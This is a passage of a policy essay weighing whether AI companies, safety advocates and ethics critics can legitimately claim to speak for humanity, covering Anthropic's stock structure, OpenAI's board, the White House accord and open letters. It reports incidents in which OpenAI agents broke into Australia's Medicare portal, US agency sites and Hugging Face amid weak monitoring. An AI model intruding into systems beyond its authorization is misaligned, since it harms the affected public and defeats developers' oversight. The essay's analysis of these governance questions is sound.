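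A billion users are also only about 12 percent of humanity, and the risks extend to people who are not users. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Görgen writes that OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10, through a public mailbox. Australians did not accept OpenAI's terms by relying on Medicare, and boycotting ChatGPT would not have protected them. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) complains more generally that AI companies deploy extremely dangerous technology without people's consent.

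The companies can fairly reply that every industry puts some risk on bystanders. Car makers do not ask each pedestrian for permission. This is acceptable because legislatures set speed limits and safety standards, and injured pedestrians can sue. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants the same tools for AI, and told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the present race would reduce the risks (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The argument from consent therefore works reasonably well for customers, but for everyone else it depends on governments having passed such laws. Liability would not help if AI caused human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

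### What developers know

The people who train a model know more than any outsider about how they made it and what it did in tests. Regulators depend on them for much of their information, and a law that ignored what they know would probably be bad. Erman and Furendal attribute this epistemic authority to OpenAI and DeepMind, and it is a good reason to listen to developers.

It is a weaker reason to let them decide. Görgen recounts that in September OpenAI admitted its agents had entered the sites of two federal agencies, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees financial markets. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions, which OpenAI had not noticed. Görgen also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had warned managers about poor monitoring of new models during tests, months before the break-in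 at Hugging Face. The employees who knew about the problem did not make the decision, and the managers replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

Developers may be the best judges of how likely a model is to escape control, but even perfect knowledge of that risk would give them no special standing to say how much of it other people should accept in exchange for faster medical research. Similarly, a surgeon can tell a patient the odds of an operation, but the patient decides whether to have it.

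### Companies with humanity in their charters

Some developers say that they work for everyone. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this means its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and its stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

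Such a commitment gives directors legal cover to turn down profitable but reckless projects, and it gives employees and journalists a standard to hold the company to. But it makes humanity a beneficiary without giving it any control. Under Delaware law, shareholders with a large enough stake can sue if the directors fail to strike the required balance, but the people the company affects cannot.

Company insiders have also described how hard it is to put the mission first. Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". The same month, Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from the company and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let its values govern its actions. Rogelberg reports both remarks. They are a reason to ask who could make Anthropic keep its promise, though neither proves that the company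 broke it.

### Who can remove the head of Anthropic or OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on the Nasdaq exchange. Owning these shares brings very little control. The company has five classes of stock:

| Class | Holder | Power |
|---|---|---|
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the directors whom the trust does not choose |
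| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| A | Public investors, and the founders again | The other 49.9% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A vote on certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | No vote, except where the law requires one |

Anthropic told investors that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Lichtenberg describes one exception. If the founders cannot reach a majority, their votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. This exception ends once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

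Formally, the board has the power to remove the chief executive. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* explains that a board selects and oversees a company's leadership, and that the trust's members have no financial stake in the company. A determined trust could replace most of the directors, and the new directors could dismiss Amodei. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and expects the founders to largely run the company until enough of them leave. Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, are two of the seven founders.

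The trust is an unusual check because few listed companies let people with no money at stake choose most of the board. Unequal voting shares, by contrast, are common (15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock). But the trust's link to humanity is very weak. In October 2026 it had one empty seat and four members: Neil Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine of a Washington security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. All four may be excellent choices, but they made their careers in leading American institutions, and no outside public chose them. Anthropic set up the trust so that trustees would elect their own successors.

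OpenAI's history shows why control shouldn't be judged by formal powers alone. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and within five days he was back in charge and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the directors of the business, and those directors can dismiss Altman. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, both elected officials, obtained safety commitments before allowing the reorganization. That gives voters in those two states a faint, indirect hold on OpenAI that people in Nairobi, for example, don't have. It is unclear whether the foundation could dismiss Altman today and make the dismissal last.

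### The lobbies' case

Companies and their trade associations also ask lawmakers for rules they like. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects their right to petition the government, just as it protects Pause AI's. A trade association also has a clear but limited mandate. Its member companies join voluntarily, pay for it and can leave, so in Montanaro's terms its authorizing constituency is easy to name.

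Lobbies usually claim to speak for a much larger group than their members, including workers and the nation. Their argument about jobs and growth has some support. Rugaber and colleagues report that investment in data centers and equipment has sped up the American economy and lifted the stock market, though they add that the market gains went to higher-income Americans. Altman expects AI to bring the greatest boom in small businesses ever seen, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). Workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI would presumably not want these lobbies to represent them.

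An American lobby can legitimately raise national competitiveness with Congress. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta argue that American developers should release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, or lose market share to Chinese rivals that already do. But this argument is hard to reconcile with a claim to speak for humanity, which includes people in the countries that lose the competition. The industry also has no single view, since Anthropic declined in July to endorse open-weight models.

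Companies can also lobby for regulation, as Anthropic did in October 2026 when it took a draft bill on frontier AI safety to federal lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) allows that a generous reader could see the bill as a sincere attempt to prevent the worst, but calls it a bad joke. In 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that Anthropic's warnings about cyberattacks served people who wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain.

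A company needs no mandate to draft a bill, since any authority the bill gains comes from Congress passing it. Merchant's worry still applies, because whoever writes the first draft tends to set the terms of the debate, including here the number of casualties at which a government may act. Legislators therefore have good reason to seek out other drafts, and the companies' spending on campaigns and lobbying makes this pressing.

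### What the company heads concede

Few executives claim in public that they ought to be in charge. Amodei told *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that no one had elected him and that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies", which he gave as one reason he had always supported regulation. In February 2026 he told an Indian podcast that there was "a certain randomness" to who ended up leading AI companies, and that power had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident", according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026).

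Anthropic's CEO went furthest in a CBS interview in September 2026. He said he would give up the technology to "the right combination of governments", but not to a single government, which could abuse it as easily as a single company could. When asked whether he meant handing over the company, he softened this to "some kind of oversight, some kind of joint governance" by democratically elected governments, which would be "the work of years". In November he denied an Axios report linking his company to the idea that people should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI, and insisted that AI must remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

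Altman also worries about concentrated control, but he draws a different conclusion. "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he said in August 2026. He fears that people frightened of AI will give up too much liberty for safety, which SiliconANGLE reads as a criticism of Amodei and of calls for more government regulation. It is unclear what control by "people" means. If it means billions of individual choices about how to use AI, this is the market argument again, with the same gaps. If it means decisions people make together, Altman will need some institution to make them, and elected government is the main one available.

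These admissions count in the two men's favour, because an executive who says that nobody elected him and asks for rules has not falsely claimed a mandate. But Lovely points out that Amodei thinks joint governance is years away, while writing that "powerful AI", by which he means something like a country of geniuses in a data center, could arrive as soon as next year. On that schedule, the companies would make the most important decisions before anyone with a better claim was ready. Amodei could reply that if his company stopped alone, less careful rivals would make those decisions instead. He may be right, but having a reason to keep that power would not give him permission to use it.

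Lovely's more basic complaint is that companies ask people how they would adjust AI but never whether to build it. He argues that a legitimate democratic process for a technology this important would start with that question.

### Asking the public

The best-known attempt to involve the public is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. The organizers asked about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative of the country's adults in age, gender, income and region, to help choose rules for a chatbot. Participants voted on short statements on an online platform called Polis and could add their own. The organizers then turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of written principles that a company uses to train a model.

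Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the one it had written itself. The two documents shared about half of their ideas, but the public's version put more weight on objectivity and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. The resulting models were about equally capable, and people who tried them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and race. This result is modest but encouraging, because ordinary people wrote usable rules that by one measure worked better than the company's.

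The exercise left Anthropic in charge. The participants wrote a constitution for an experimental model, although Lovely describes them as updating the one for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. When Anthropic released Claude 3 the following year, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights. Anthropic chose the topic, the participants' country and the method, and then decided how much of their work to use. Lovely calls such exercises little more than dressed-up "market research" because the companies are free to ignore them.

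Other developers have consulted people outside the United States. In 2023 Meta held a forum where about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States deliberated on how chatbots should behave. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in various countries, compared their views with its Model Spec (the document that sets out how its models should act) and changed some passages as a result. Google DeepMind's best-known work in this area was a 2024 study of an AI mediator that helped groups in Britain find common ground on political questions. It was not a consultation about the company's own models.

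Calling all this "market research" seems slightly too harsh, because a business that only wanted to sell more would have little reason to publish the points on which the public disagreed with it. A company that listens in this way may be acting as what Erman and Furendal call an agent of democracy, but it is still not a democratic agent. Lovely is also right about the agenda, since none of these consultations asked whether the company should build the next model at all. It is hard to imagine a company asking that, which is a reason to leave the question to an independent body. Lovely's prediction that the public would say no is still untested.

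Amodei has suggested that "systems of representative government" could one day have input into Claude's constitution. He added, in the February podcast that Lovely quotes, that he would not do it today because the legislative process is so slow. Legislatures are slow, but partly because they have to hear people who disagree.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Because Trump was elected, the agreement raises the question of whether the six companies receive some of his mandate. He encouraged that idea when he told reporters that the document was "almost like a constitution" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026).

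The text supports a humbler reading. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company agrees to:

1. monitor what its models can do during training and use, and keep them from hacking into systems;
2. have an internal team check that these controls work;
3. hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them as well;
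4. have an independent committee of its own board receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The accord delegates no public authority to the companies. To do so, the government would have had to give them some power over other people that they did not already have, as states did with the Red Cross. All four commitments concern a company's own models, which it already fully controlled. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and the signatories left open whether to turn the steps into law later.

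It also does not make them accountable to the public. Görgen points out that no public authority receives the audit reports or can punish a company that breaks its promises. At Meta, the reports would go to a board committee, and Mark Zuckerberg, who signed the accord, controls the board's election through his special shares. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for violators without naming any. Trump suggested an oversight committee of about ten people but did not define its powers.

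Defenders see the accord as a sensible compromise. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that it balances regulation with the freedom innovation needs, including innovation in safety. Outside audits could catch intrusions that companies miss, and companies are easier to embarrass into keeping a public promise than a private one. However, some signatories were already doing much of this, so the accord may change less than the ceremony suggested.

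The companies did gain recognition. The president accepted them as fit to supervise themselves, much as the G7 leaders had in June when they seated Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at their own table. In Guasti and Geissel's terms, this is acceptance by an audience, which does not show whether their constituency accepts them. It can still have large effects. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's response to a run of alarming safety failures. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. If Sacks's view prevails, the companies will keep their discretion because the government, though it has transferred none of its powers, has declined to use them.

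The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could grow into something closer to governing. Since July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a joint body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. One of its tasks would be to define how companies report incidents. An industry body can have a public mandate for such work. For example, American stockbrokers fund FINRA, which writes rules for them, but the SEC supervises it and must approve most of its rules before they take effect. But Altman has told OpenAI's employees that the AI companies will have to create their body without the government.

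## The case for safety advocates

In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined leading academics in signing a warning that AI could cause human extinction. Two other prominent statements have followed. In these texts, the signatories warn and make demands, but they don't claim that humanity authorized them. Some of them have come much closer to claiming this when promoting the texts.

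### Three statements, sentence by sentence

The signatories of the one-sentence 2023 statement agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023).

The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. They would lift the prohibition only once most scientists agree that developers can proceed safely and keep control, and once the project has "strong public buy-in". The wording appears in the institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026).

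More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", first published on July 28, 2026. Mowshowitz reproduces all seven sentences of the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The table paraphrases and sorts the three texts.

| Statement | Sentence | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Warning and a very general policy demand |
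| Superintelligence, 2025 | Nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Policy demand, and in part a demand that the public decide |
| Pacing, 2026 | AI could make the future much better, but this is not guaranteed | Mild warning |
| | Leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research | Warning |
| | Capabilities may outrun people's ability to understand or control AI | Warning |
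| | Industry, government and society may need the option to buy time | Warning, with a claim about society's interests |
| | Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone | Warning |
| | The world lacks the tools to pace progress deliberately | Warning |
| | The US government should support an international effort to develop them | Policy demand |

None of these sentences claims to speak for humanity. The organizers of the first two statements wrote in their prefaces that they wanted to show how many "experts and public figures" shared their concern, which is a modest and accurate description of who signed (AlterNet, *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*; *Statement on Superintelligence*, online copy).

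The publicity made larger claims. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, complained that no developer had been asking humanity whether superintelligence was acceptable. "We did – and they think it's unacceptable," he said. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the institute had polled 2,000 adults in the United States, and 64 percent of them wanted superintelligence to wait. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 percent of Americans did not want a race to build it. He seems to have inferred this from the 5 percent who supported the unregulated status quo, but people who don't support the status quo may want many different things or have no view. Safety advocates would rightly object if Altman polled 2,000 Americans and announced humanity's opinion, because the poll would leave out the other 96 percent of the world.

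The signatories also demand public support only for lifting the ban, not for imposing it. They don't explain which public has to agree or how to measure its agreement. They also disagree about what they signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", while another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban.

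The employees differ even more. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. His colleague Vie McCoy signed the same letter but opposes a stop and looks forward to "a pantheon of artificial superintelligences". Signatories can therefore claim each other's support only for the letter's short text, not for anything they later add to it.

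### Why a warning needs no mandate

Safety advocates can argue that they don't need a public mandate to warn people of a danger. A geologist who thinks a dam may burst does not need the villagers' votes before telling them. The villagers can ignore the warning or ask another geologist, and hearing it puts them in a better position to decide for themselves. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, defended the 2023 statement on these grounds when he told Australia's ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (Vincent, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*). This argument seems right, and it covers most of what the advocates have written, but it would not justify imposing a response, such as ordering the villagers to evacuate.

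Warnings should come from people who know the subject, and the signatories include leading experts. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, then the two most cited computer scientists, signed the 2023 list, as did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed the 2026 letter, as did Anthropic's chief science officer. Their expertise, like the companies', is a better reason to listen to them than to let them decide.

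Some of them agree and ask for the public to decide. Bengio wants the public to have "a much stronger say in decisions that will shape our collective future". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI commented that democratic processes should set the pace of progress, but that they can't while the public and policymakers lack the information they need. These are individual views, however. "Pacing the Frontier" itself is a request to one government and leaves open who would decide whether to use the tools once they existed.

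Advocates also sometimes speak against their own financial interest, which makes them more credible. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. (The company later said that it would not take such shares back.)

The employees who signed in 2026 took a smaller risk. A slowdown could reduce the value of their shares, but the letter doesn't commit any company to slow down, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous, according to a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*. Swante Scholz, a Google employee, was braver, using a real name to write that the company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely.

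A few people who press for limits hold elected office. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws call recent cases of AI agents hacking companies "a warning shot to us all". Voters chose these lawmakers and can dismiss them, so the objection that safety advocates lack a mandate does not apply to them within their own states. Mary Robinson and Kersti Kaljulaid, former presidents of Ireland and Estonia who each signed one of the earlier statements, no longer have an electoral mandate.

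### A narrow base

The most common complaint is that safety advocates are unlike the people they want to protect. Transformer describes a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Women are more than twice as concerned about AI as men, according to a 2025 report that Transformer cites, but few work in AI safety, especially in technical roles. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and trains people to make videos about AI safety, asks how advocates can know how he feels if their movement doesn't include people like him.

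Some insiders agree. In a survey of 17 prominent safety experts about the community's biggest mistakes, insularity was among the main complaints. For years, advocates had preferred private meetings with officials and executives to public campaigns, partly because they feared publicity would set off a race to build the technology.

The advocates' best reply is that extinction would kill everyone, so they share the interest they are defending whether or not they are representative. They can also point to the superintelligence statement, whose signatories include Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. This political range makes it hard to dismiss the statement as the project of one party or profession. The group is socially narrow, though, since almost all the people named in the press release are prominent and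 from rich countries.

The commentator Anton Leicht argues instead that advocates shouldn't try to be a popular movement. He thinks their main assets are expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run mass campaign could damage both. He also shares the movement's old worry that everyday concerns would draw attention away from the risk of extinction. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First calls this attitude "anti-politics" and replies that Congress will listen to whichever constituencies turn up. Leicht's strategy may well be better for passing a technical law. But a group that follows it has to rest its case on being right, and should stop saying that the public supports it.

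### Donors and employers

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp object to the "outsized resources" behind this part of the debate. They report that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with roots in effective altruism (a movement that tries to use quantitative reasoning to do good), directed $336 million to AI safety research. In 2022 its technology fellowship placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. In Montanaro's terms, the donors are the authorizing constituency, and they include few of the people who might die in an AI catastrophe.

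Advocates answer that their opponents have more money. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by AI executives and investors, claims to have raised $140 million. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo and colleagues add that papers on bias, fairness and similar concerns outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. These figures count against the idea that safety money has bought the whole debate. They don't answer the complaint about accountability, because having richer opponents doesn't make a group less dependent on a single donor.

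The other complaint is that many signatories work for the companies they warn about. Tallinn, who co-created Skype and helped found the Future of Life Institute, was an early investor in DeepMind. Daniel Filan, a safety researcher, asked people to imagine that the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people very worried about climate change. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that those who voice the loudest fears about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

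Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, makes a more precise version of this criticism about a similar letter by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including executives and co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He notes that the signatories call for guardrails and institutions without saying who should pay for or control them, and without giving anyone a specific obligation. Most of this also applies to "Pacing the Frontier". Its one request is to the US government, and the signatories don't ask their employers to do anything.

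They reply that no company can usefully slow down alone, because less careful rivals would overtake it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they therefore want neutral, government-backed rules that would bind every company at once and let outsiders verify a slowdown. The argument is reasonable, but companies could do more without waiting for the US government. When he signed, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, urged laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily.

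The signatories also don't speak for their colleagues. By one count on the first evening, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and DeepMind. These figures are rough, and many employees had probably not seen the letter yet, but it would still have been an overstatement to say that AI workers wanted a slowdown plan.

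### Crowding out other questions

AI Now calls artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level abilities) "the argument to end all other arguments". By that argument, wages, surveillance and the climate can all wait if such a system is about to save or destroy the world. The institute thinks talk of existential risk has narrowed policy to a choice between speeding AI up and slowing it down. It also thinks such talk has made technical people the experts on medicine, schools and work, where nurses, parents and workers had been fighting for a say.

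Müller and Spielkamp trace the problem to a style of calculation. Multiplying even a 1 percent chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live gives an expected loss greater than any harm to people alive today. The result looks neutral because nobody favors extinction, but it implicitly ranks one moral view above others, including the view that benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh violations of basic rights. They accept that future people matter and that long-term risks deserve attention, but they object to a framework that settles political trade-offs by arithmetic before anyone has debated them.

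Advocates can answer that concern about existential risk doesn't distract from present harms. The press release for the 2023 statement called it "crucial" to address harms that AI is already causing. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and found that stories about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. The AI Futures Project observed in 2025 that most American AI bills dealt with issues like bias, privacy and child abuse images, and that no bill on catastrophic misalignment had become law.

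This is good evidence about public opinion and fairly good evidence about legislation up to that point. It is less relevant to AI Now's complaint about who gets treated as an expert, because a Senate forum has a limited number of seats, even though the public can worry about two things at once.

### Limiting freedom on contested evidence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024). They start from the liberal democratic principle that a government may not restrict people because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". A government that restricts AI development because of an estimated risk must therefore be able to justify the estimate to the people the restriction would disadvantage, such as those who benefit from open models.

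They argue that it can't, because each way of justifying a probability fails here:

- **Past cases.** Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from earlier accidents, but nothing comparable to extinction by AI has ever happened.
- **Theory.** Scientists can calculate the risk from asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed many small impacts. No such model exists for AI.
- **Judgement.** Forecasters can offer an informed guess, but the guesses differ enormously. In a 2022 tournament the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

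A good track record does not help much with the last problem. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 percent. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. Someone who greatly overestimates the probability of rare disasters can therefore have an excellent record for a lifetime.

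Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible. They place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, a principle they repeated in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. A review in the online law journal Jotwell points out that they object only to safety laws they consider too aggressive, not to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

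This argument applies whether or not anyone elected the advocates. It would apply equally to a parliament with a perfect mandate, because on this view a majority vote does not justify restricting people for reasons they can reasonably reject.

The AI Futures Project replies that deep uncertainty is no reason to treat something as safe. In early March 2020, some commentators considered a global coronavirus pandemic too speculative to prepare for because the prediction rested on unproven assumptions. In one case, forecasters' estimates of the annual risk of dying in a nuclear war differed by a factor of ten, but governments prepare for nuclear war anyway. The project also challenges the principle's proponents by asking whether a commitment to prevent AI from entrenching discrimination would pass the same test, given how controversial beliefs about discrimination are.

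That last point is only partly convincing, because investigators can document a biased hiring system but not an extinction. The others are stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor argue persuasively that the numbers are mostly guesses, but none of the three statements contains a number. Uncertainty should also weaken their own claim that restricting development is likely to increase existential risk. They conceded that better evidence might one day change the assessment, and some has arrived since 2024, notably the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The break-in is weak evidence about extinction, but it makes loss of control harder to dismiss as speculation.

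Their principle also applies very differently to the three statements. A prohibition on superintelligence restricts people directly, so it needs the kind of justification they demand. "Pacing the Frontier" would satisfy the principle fairly easily, since developing tools for a slowdown restricts nobody until someone uses them.

### Who can hold the advocates to account

The five questions give different answers for different advocates:

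| Question | Campaign groups | Employees who signed | Sponsors of state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorized them? | Boards, donors and members | Nobody; they signed for themselves | Voters in their districts |
| Who can remove them? | Boards, and donors by withdrawing money | Employers, from their jobs | The same voters |
| Whom do they resemble? | Mostly educated people in rich countries | Other well-paid technology workers | Other state politicians, and their voters to some extent |
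| Who accepts their claim? | Many public figures and some officials; the public only in part | OpenAI and Anthropic, which endorsed the letter | The legislatures that passed their bills |
| What power do they hold? | Persuasion, money and access | Inside knowledge, and labor the companies need | Votes on binding laws |

Campaign groups can discipline their own people quickly. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, as its director of public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later. Clips had surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the laboratories and "burn them down". He said he regretted the wording and had meant shutting them down. The check worked, but it came from his employer, and the public he was supposed to engage had no part in hiring or dismissing him.

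Nobody can do the same for the movement as a whole, because it has no members' assembly and no recognized leader. Influence belongs to whoever funds the work, employs the best-known researchers or knows the right people. Some insiders estimate that more than half of the movement's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The funder has never claimed to lead the movement, which makes the problem harder because it holds no position that people could vote it out of.

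### Attempts to widen the base

Since 2025, several groups have tried to reach people outside their usual audience. Singh's Frame Fellowship trains creators for eight weeks to explain AI safety on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. The Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign called Protect What's Human in February 2026, a month before the Pro-Human Declaration. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had long treated public persuasion as a distraction from technical work, but they met Senator Bernie Sanders that February, and Soares spoke at the San Francisco protest in March.

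Most of these efforts do more to enlarge the audience than to share control. Sherman wants "an army of surrogates who are regular people" to carry the message into their own communities. That might help a lot with persuasion, but the surrogates would be delivering a message someone else wrote. McCoy's approach would share more control, because he would build the coalition around issues people already care about, namely jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. Advocates would then have to accept that their new allies might rank extinction last, as the public did in a 2025 poll.

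Safety advocates have discussed choosing spokespeople but have not done so. In 2026 some members of the movement called for formal leaders, arguing that a community cannot take back influence it never granted. One suggestion, perhaps not entirely serious, was to group people by their opinions and give each group seats on a board. Anyone setting up such a board would first have to decide whether people who want to ban advanced AI belong to the same movement as people who work at Anthropic to make it safer. Soares's reaction to "Pacing the Frontier" suggests how hard that would be. He welcomed its admission that society might need to buy time, but called its phrase about realizing AI's potential "bullshit".

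## The case for ethics critics

Ethics critics mostly speak about particular people already harmed by AI systems, such as a defendant with an inflated risk score or a Black patient whom a medical model failed to send for a scan. They argue that few others represent these people, and that people close to a harm know things about it that outsiders miss. A critic may therefore claim to speak with the affected people, or for them when they can't speak for themselves.

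### People with few other representatives

Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. According to *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), it overestimates the risk for Black people compared with white people who have similar profiles. The court is the customer, so a defendant who distrusts the program can't switch to a rival the way a dissatisfied chatbot user can. Voting may not help much either, because most American states bar prisoners from voting, and a Kenyan who labels training data for an American developer has no vote in the United States.

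Müller and Spielkamp say AlgorithmWatch tries to make such people visible. The group investigates the conditions of workers who train AI and the spread of data centers into European communities. It also studied language models around regional elections in Germany and a national election in Switzerland, and found that the models' safeguards against misinformation did not reliably recognize regional candidates, a problem that people debating the future of humanity would probably never have found.

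Many critics distrust any claim about humanity as a whole. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) compares two American documents. SB 1047, a California bill, was mainly meant to stop models from causing mass casualties or huge financial damage, while the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights focused more on harms like discrimination. A model could meet the standard in either document and fail the other, so anyone who calls a model safe still has to say for whom. Kamala Harris, then vice president, made the same point at the 2023 AI summit in Britain. She described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, then asked, "is that not existential for her?"

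Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022), in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, trace the problem to Western philosophy, which they say has long treated the privileged white man as the standard human being. They argue that philosophers made supposedly universal principles with him in mind. This is a good reason to ask anyone who speaks for "humanity" whom they include, but it doesn't show that people have no interests in common. A critic who says that everybody deserves fair treatment also relies on a universal principle.

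### What closeness to harm teaches

The claim about knowledge comes from standpoint theory, which Jacobin's *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022) traces to Marxism and the women's liberation movement. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò gives a textbook version: what people know depends partly on their place in society, marginalized people are better placed to learn some things, and researchers should plan their work accordingly. For example, a woman whose benefits stop because a program flagged her as a fraud soon learns how long an appeal takes and what her family must do without in the meantime, while the engineer who wrote the program may know neither.

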